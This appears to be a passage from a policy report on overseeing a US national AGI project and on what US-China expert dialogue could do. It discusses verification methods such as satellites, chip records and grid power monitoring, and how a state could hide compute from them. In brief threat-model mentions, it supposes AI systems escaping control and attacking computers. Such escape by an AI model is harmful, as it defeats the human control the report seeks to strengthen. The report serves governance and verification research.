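The scientists of the Manhattan Project had no such system when they tried to object. The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic energy, had a panel of four physicists, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise attack on Japan and recommended demonstrating the bomb first. The panel replied that it could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb programme, gathered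 about 70 signatures for a petition to Truman. He sent it through official channels, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

A better channel might have got the petition to the president in time but might not have changed his decision. The question about the atmosphere had a technical answer that everyone could accept, whereas the use of the bomb depended on how people weighed American lives, Japanese lives and relations with the Soviet Union. Disputes over AGI would often involve both technical questions and value judgments. For example, engineers might agree that a model had a 2 percent chance of escaping control and still disagree about whether to run it.

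### Congress and the courts

Congress would create the board, pay for the project and decide each year whether to continue it. The Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office could monitor the project. The inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, with a public version that leaves out secret material, and the Government Accountability Office examined Operation Warp Speed in 2021. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has enough technical knowledge to judge an AGI project, so she also wants specialised auditors.

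Secrecy could defeat this oversight. During the Second World War, only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the Manhattan Project was for, although Congress was paying for it. The law that created an AGI project could require it to brief a larger committee whose technical staff had their own clearances. The committee might still approve whatever the president asked for if it believed China was about to win.

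Courts could protect an employee whom the project had punished, or rule that the president had ignored the board. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task if they reasonably feared death or serious injury. But this right does not let a worker stop others from doing the task. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, and the government can sometimes end a lawsuit by arguing that it would expose state secrets.

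### How could a government impose these rules?

Contracts are the simplest tool. A government that pays a company to build AI can demand security measures, audits and the right to stop the work, and can withhold payment if the company refuses. But this gives the government little power over companies with plenty of their own money, which spend far more than even the Genesis Mission's billions.

A government can also offer help that companies cannot get elsewhere. National laboratories have secret knowledge about nuclear weapons and the electricity grid that outsiders need to test AI models properly for some dangers. By 2024 the Energy Department was using its facilities to assess whether AI models threatened critical infrastructure, energy security or national security, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). A government could reserve this help, and large amounts of public computing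 power, for companies that accepted its rules, though a company that needed neither could still refuse.

So far, the federal government has mostly negotiated. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order the following month directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for examining models before release. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that developers would give the government access up to 30 days in advance. The figure was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

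The government then kept its testing framework private. Critics cited by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, worry that this could give some companies a head start. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests are any good.

Licensing would cover companies that had no government contract. Before training a model above a certain size or ability, a developer would have to prove that the work was safe and get permission. Nuclear power stations in the United States already need a similar licence. Congress would have to pass a law, and officials would have to keep the threshold up to date, because better algorithms can make a small model as dangerous as a large one used to be. Licensing could also favour big companies that can afford the paperwork.

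Emergency powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act, would be faster, though a court might reject some uses. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using this law to put Nvidia's engineers to work on chips that could verify compliance with a treaty. But a president who declared an emergency to build AGI sooner would be unlikely to use those powers to slow the work down. A permanent licensing law and a board created by Congress would be better safeguards, with contracts setting out the details for each company.

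### Could safety staff make a race respectable?

People who oppose a crash programme have a reason to refuse to help design one. If respected safety researchers joined, the government could point to them whenever anyone called the programme reckless. Their presence might also persuade legislators to fund it and nervous engineers to stay, even if their advice didn't slow it down. Safer methods could even encourage haste by making speed seem less dangerous, as in the hypothetical race between two countries.

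The Manhattan Project gives this objection some support. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the government set up the panel of four physicists partly to placate scientists who were worried about using the bomb and starting an arms race with the Soviet Union. The panel did not prevent either. The two most obvious acts of dissent, the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, came from scientists outside it.

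Supporters of early involvement reply that experts have the most influence before a programme's terms are fixed. By the time the Chicago scientists objected, the bomb was almost ready and the government had spent nearly $2 billion. They had much more success a few months later, when Congress was deciding who would control atomic energy in peacetime. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The comparison is imperfect, because by then the war was over and the scientists could speak in public, but it suggests that they had more influence while the decision was still open.

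Cost is another reason to start early. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers work on risks before the final training run, when doing so is least burdensome. Changing a plan is far less expensive than discarding a finished model, which may waste billions of dollars and embarrass the people who approved it.

However, others can also influence a programme early. The companies that disliked a 90-day wait also had a chance to comment before the president signed the order, and the wait in the final version was about a third as long. Safety researchers who help design a programme may find that better-funded lobbyists have already shaped it.

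The objection is therefore strongest against people who join a programme after its goals are fixed and who can only give advice. Researchers invited earlier could make their help conditional on a published charter, a board with veto power, and the freedom to resign and explain why. If the government refuses all three, they will have learned something important about the programme before joining it.

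## What could U.S.-China dialogue do about national AGI projects?

Dialogue between American and Chinese experts probably could not stop a government determined to build AGI first, but it could make a national project less likely to begin by mistake and less dangerous if it began anyway. Experts could correct false beliefs about secret programmes, compare safety methods, prepare warnings about accidents and draft limits that inspectors could check. But all of this eventually needs things only governments can provide, such as access to buildings, electricity records or commitments that bind the state.

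### Correcting false beliefs

The easiest mistakes for dialogue to correct are about public facts. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, collects essays that draw on the 14 rounds of talks between Tsinghua and Brookings. In one essay, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that the United States began systematically preparing for AGI in 2016, with a report by the Obama administration, but that report expected general AI to be decades away. Lu also calls Stargate the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, but President Biden signed that order a week before private investors announced Stargate.

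Lu could help Americans in return. He writes that China's strategy documents do not use the term AGI, and that the state treats AI as infrastructure to be spread across the whole economy. Americans who suspect a hidden programme could ask him which ministry would run one and where it would get its chips.

Hidden programmes are much harder to discuss, because a guilty government would deny having one. Denials may also achieve little. By defectors' accounts, the Soviet biological weapons programme continued partly because the Soviets did not believe that the United States had renounced these weapons. In a passage that Founders Pledge quotes, Ken Alibek wrote that even if Soviet intelligence found no concrete evidence of offensive American research, "there could be no doubt that such work continued." Someone who reasons this way takes a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, so no denial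 can reassure them.

Alibek believed the United States had an offensive biological weapons programme until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw no sign of one. By his account, some officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that it existed. The visit could correct an honest mistake but could not persuade people who needed the threat to justify their own work. Defectors had reason to present the Soviet programme as a response to American behaviour, so their accounts may exaggerate how much the programme depended on a misunderstanding.

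Some Americans now talk about China in a similar way. Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S. commission that recommended an AGI Manhattan Project, said in May 2025 that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain", adding, "We should assume that at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). This is a reasonable warning against complacency, but anyone who judged evidence by it would have to dismiss both Chinese denials and satellite images that showed no sign of a secret project. Kuiken estimated that an American project would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, so acting on a false assumption could be expensive.

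### How much should a denial count?

Suppose American officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret AGI project. At a dialogue, Chinese experts deny it. If there were no project, they would deny it 95 percent of the time, but might occasionally boast or refuse to answer. If there were a project, they would still deny it 70 percent of the time, because they might be lying or might not know. Officials then look at satellite images and records of chip purchases. These would show no sign of a project 90 percent of the time if there were none, and 30 percent of the time if there were one.

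These numbers are invented. To see their effect, imagine 1,000 equally likely situations, 200 of them with a secret project.

| What officials know | Situations with a project | Situations without one | Chance of a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 200 | 800 | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| The experts deny it | 200 × 0.70 = 140 | 800 × 0.95 = 760 | 140 / 900 = about 16% |
| The physical evidence also looks clean | 140 × 0.30 = 42 | 760 × 0.90 = 684 | 42 / 726 = about 6% |

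The denial barely changes the officials' estimate, because the experts would probably say the same thing either way. Most of the change comes from the physical evidence, which would have lowered the estimate from 20 percent to about 8 percent even without any dialogue.

Dialogue could be more useful when the physical evidence looks suspicious. If the experts denied the project but a satellite had photographed an unexplained data centre, the estimated probability that the project exists would rise to about 56 percent, so nearly half of these alarms would be false. A Chinese expert who could name the building's owner, or arrange for someone to see inside, would give analysts something to check before the U.S. government reacted.

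The starting belief matters too. An official who began at 90 percent would still be at about 69 percent after the denial and the clean physical evidence. An official who made essentially Alibek's mistake, and thought a secret project would look just as clean as no project, would learn nothing from the satellites and stay at 16 percent.

Participants should therefore offer facts that the other side can check. They could easily deny that there is a secret project even if there were one. Lying in a list of the country's largest data centres, with their owners and power supplies, would be riskier, because one false entry could expose the lie. The list could also reveal secrets, so Chinese participants might need official permission to share it.

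### What can outsiders check without permission?

Satellites are good at finding large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how the research group looks for huge cooling systems in satellite images and compares the images with building permits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it. A project to build the world's most powerful AI would probably draw far more than 10 megawatts.

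A data centre's purpose is harder to determine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch itself says even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A government could therefore hide a programme by renting space in an already known data centre.

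It could also disguise the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers sites under the sea, in mines and in ordinary industrial buildings. Underwater sites would be very hard to operate because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. Ordinary industrial buildings are the easiest disguise because deliveries to them attract little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

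Chip records leave gaps as well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's work, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. China also gets some chips illegally. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely around 140,000. That would be enough for a very large cluster if one buyer could collect them all.

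A careful Chinese project might therefore look clean more than 30 percent of the time. If it looked clean 60 percent of the time, the final estimate in the example would be about 11 percent instead of 6.

Small research groups are even harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that secret AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips. It suggests that intelligence agencies should interview researchers and people close to them, and set up secure ways for insiders to report secret projects. Dialogue participants should not try to recruit informants, because that would destroy the dialogue, but they might notice if a leading scientist stopped publishing or coming to conferences.

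### AI safety in parallel

Two rival AGI projects would probably not admit each other's inspectors. Each country would still benefit if the other's project were safer, because an AI system that escaped from a Chinese data centre could attack American computers. The parallel approach is based on this reasoning. Each country acts for its own reasons and shares what it learns. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" and proposes Track 2 dialogues for the less sensitive subjects and official talks for the rest.

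Sheehan wants each side to become confident that the other understands the risks, which does not require them to trust each other's intentions. If a Chinese official says that China takes loss of control "very seriously", an American can ask how its testers look for the problem and how the tests have failed. Follow-up questions usually reveal whether someone has done this work or is repeating a slogan. Because expertise is harder to fake than a promise, asking such questions is a good use of a meeting between specialists. The answers still would not show whether a project's leaders listened to their testers.

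Experts could jointly write template rules for when an AGI project should stop. The rules would list the abilities that should make developers pause, say who could order the pause, and describe the evidence needed to restart. Each country could adopt them without revealing what its models can do. MacCarthy and Schonander also propose exchanging techniques for keeping AI models inside secure environments, which would be useful to a project that never released its models.

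Each country could learn from the other. For several years, China has required companies to register and test certain AI models. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from how its regulators work without copying the censorship. Some of this exchange is already happening. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare domestic rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

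But experts cannot make a secret project follow their rules. Only the government in charge could do that or let outsiders confirm that the project complies. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

### Preparing warnings

The planned U.S.-China channel for AI incidents still has no published rules, and experts could help draft them. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Xiao Qian warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous. A national AGI project would make this even harder, because the other side would already suspect the system had a military purpose.

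A warning about such a project would also be unusually embarrassing, since the government might have to admit that the project existed. Experts could design a message that explains which computers the AI system is attacking, how to recognise it and how to block it, without saying where it came from. Officials in both countries could then practise using the message in an exercise, which could usefully test whether the people playing Chinese officials believe an American claim that the attack was an accident.

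Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants the two countries to name contact points, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures. He argues that they need only accept that they share vulnerabilities, not trust each other first. This makes warnings a promising subject for Track 2 groups, which can draft a usable warning form even if they disagree about almost everything else.

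Governments would have to staff the channel and answer messages sent through it. Lim and Kok write that in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, U.S. officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The people who answer would also need to understand the messages, so the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society describes would matter.

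The present plan also leaves out companies, which would probably notice most accidents first. A state-run project might have an advantage here because officials would not have to wait for a company to report an accident, but they might also have stronger reasons to hide it.

### Drafting limits and ways to check them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, has already drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require the registration of clusters larger than about 16 H100 chips. A joint technical body would check compliance, and the United States and China would each continue to run their own checks through their intelligence agencies.

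The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. The agency has used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence from states also led it to request a special inspection in North Korea. A dialogue participant could learn whether Chinese experts find such an arrangement tolerable, without asking Beijing to accept it.

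Any treaty of this kind needs a way to check that known data centres follow the rules and that there are no hidden ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do this. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Anyone trying to cheat could probably get around these three until engineers have done much more research.

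Experts can start that research before governments want a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that work done now could reduce the cost and security concerns of later agreements. American and Chinese engineers could, for instance, attack a prototype sensor that neither country uses in a real data centre. If the sensor withstood the attacks, officials would have a device to consider when they began negotiating.

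Electricity records are an example of both what experts can do and where they need governments. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) studied how to find AI chips hidden across the American grid. A group of 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes, and would run day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they are closed. A shrewd operator would therefore put the chips behind the meter of a larger business.

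A large project could be hidden in fewer places than a small one. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. If the host site had to use at least five times that much power to avoid suspicion, only about fifty American industrial sites would be large enough, and inspectors could visit them all. Finding chips spread over many smaller sites would often take roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the U.S. workplace safety agency makes.

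A utility in British Columbia, Canada, offers an encouraging precedent. It compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers paid for, used the difference to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and eventually cut annual theft by more than 80 percent. However, the utility owned the lines it was measuring. American researchers could explain the method to Chinese engineers, but only the Chinese government could hand over grid data or let foreigners visit China's factories.

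The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has published a more ambitious proposal called Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, move existing ones into data centres that both could audit, and raise the permitted level of AI ability together. The forecasters think the countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). This is more than Epoch has traced, partly because governments could demand manufacturers' sales records. But that would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips unlocated.

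The forecasters calculate that a secret project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A passage quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog gives such a project a less than 10 percent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough. A reader replied that China might gain from cheating even if the secret project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the forecasters also acknowledge "substantial uncertainty," so the 10 percent figure is a weak basis for promising a president that a secret project would fail.

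Even perfect inspections would not settle the hardest political questions. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the governments would still have to decide who kept the lead and who could inspect sites linked to the armed forces. Plan A would give Chinese companies time to catch up, which might appeal to Beijing but would probably be unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a large American lead would have the opposite problem. Only the two leaders can choose a deal, though experts can work out which ones inspectors could check.

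### Would anyone who knew the truth attend?

Scientists in a secret programme could not discuss their work at a dialogue. Other scientists who attended might believe that no programme existed. Even most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know its purpose, and most physicists outside the project could have said even less about it.

Supporters of dialogue can reply that people outside a secret project know useful things. A Chinese professor may know whether companies are short of chips or whether former students have taken jobs they cannot discuss. China Focus argues that the United States should see such conversations as "intelligence, not concession". People inside the project can also read published safety methods, even if they can never meet the people who wrote them.

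Even with these replies, the denial itself remains unreliable. A government that wanted to deceive its rival would do well to send honest scientists who knew nothing about the project, because their sincerity would make the false message more convincing. Listeners should therefore ask the experts how they would know if a project existed. If they would not know, they are just as likely to deny a project when it exists as when it doesn't, so their denial should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is one.

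### Could talking about AGI projects encourage them?

If Americans keep asking about a Chinese AGI programme, Chinese officials may conclude that Washington has one or that China needs one. Organisers can reasonably answer that the idea is already public. A U.S. congressional commission recommended such a programme in 2024, and Chinese scholars write about Stargate and the Genesis Mission in essays on AGI.

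A private briefing about what Americans seem to fear attracts more attention from a busy minister than a public proposal does, so a dialogue could draw it to the idea of an "AGI Manhattan Project". Organisers could reduce this danger by asking about chip supplies, testing and accidents instead of inviting people to discuss such a project, but they cannot entirely avoid the subject if they want to correct false beliefs about it.

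Honest answers could be alarming too. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, thinks competition in military AI is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because both countries want to use the technology to gain an advantage. If he is right, organisers should not promise that more information will make a race less likely.

### Could safety help speed up a rival?

Sheehan argues that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. If a technical exchange seems too risky, he would move to a more general discussion of testing. His principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability precisely enough to apply it to methods that improve both.

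The benefit also depends on how the rival responds to the extra safety. As the example of a race between two countries showed, leaders who think haste has become less dangerous may hurry. Shortening testing by six months could then matter more than the 2 percent gain in capability.

Experts could begin by sharing rules for pausing, procedures for reporting accidents and ways to protect staff who raise concerns. These offer little military advantage because they would not teach a rival how to build a more powerful model. But they would do little good in a project whose leaders were unwilling to stop.
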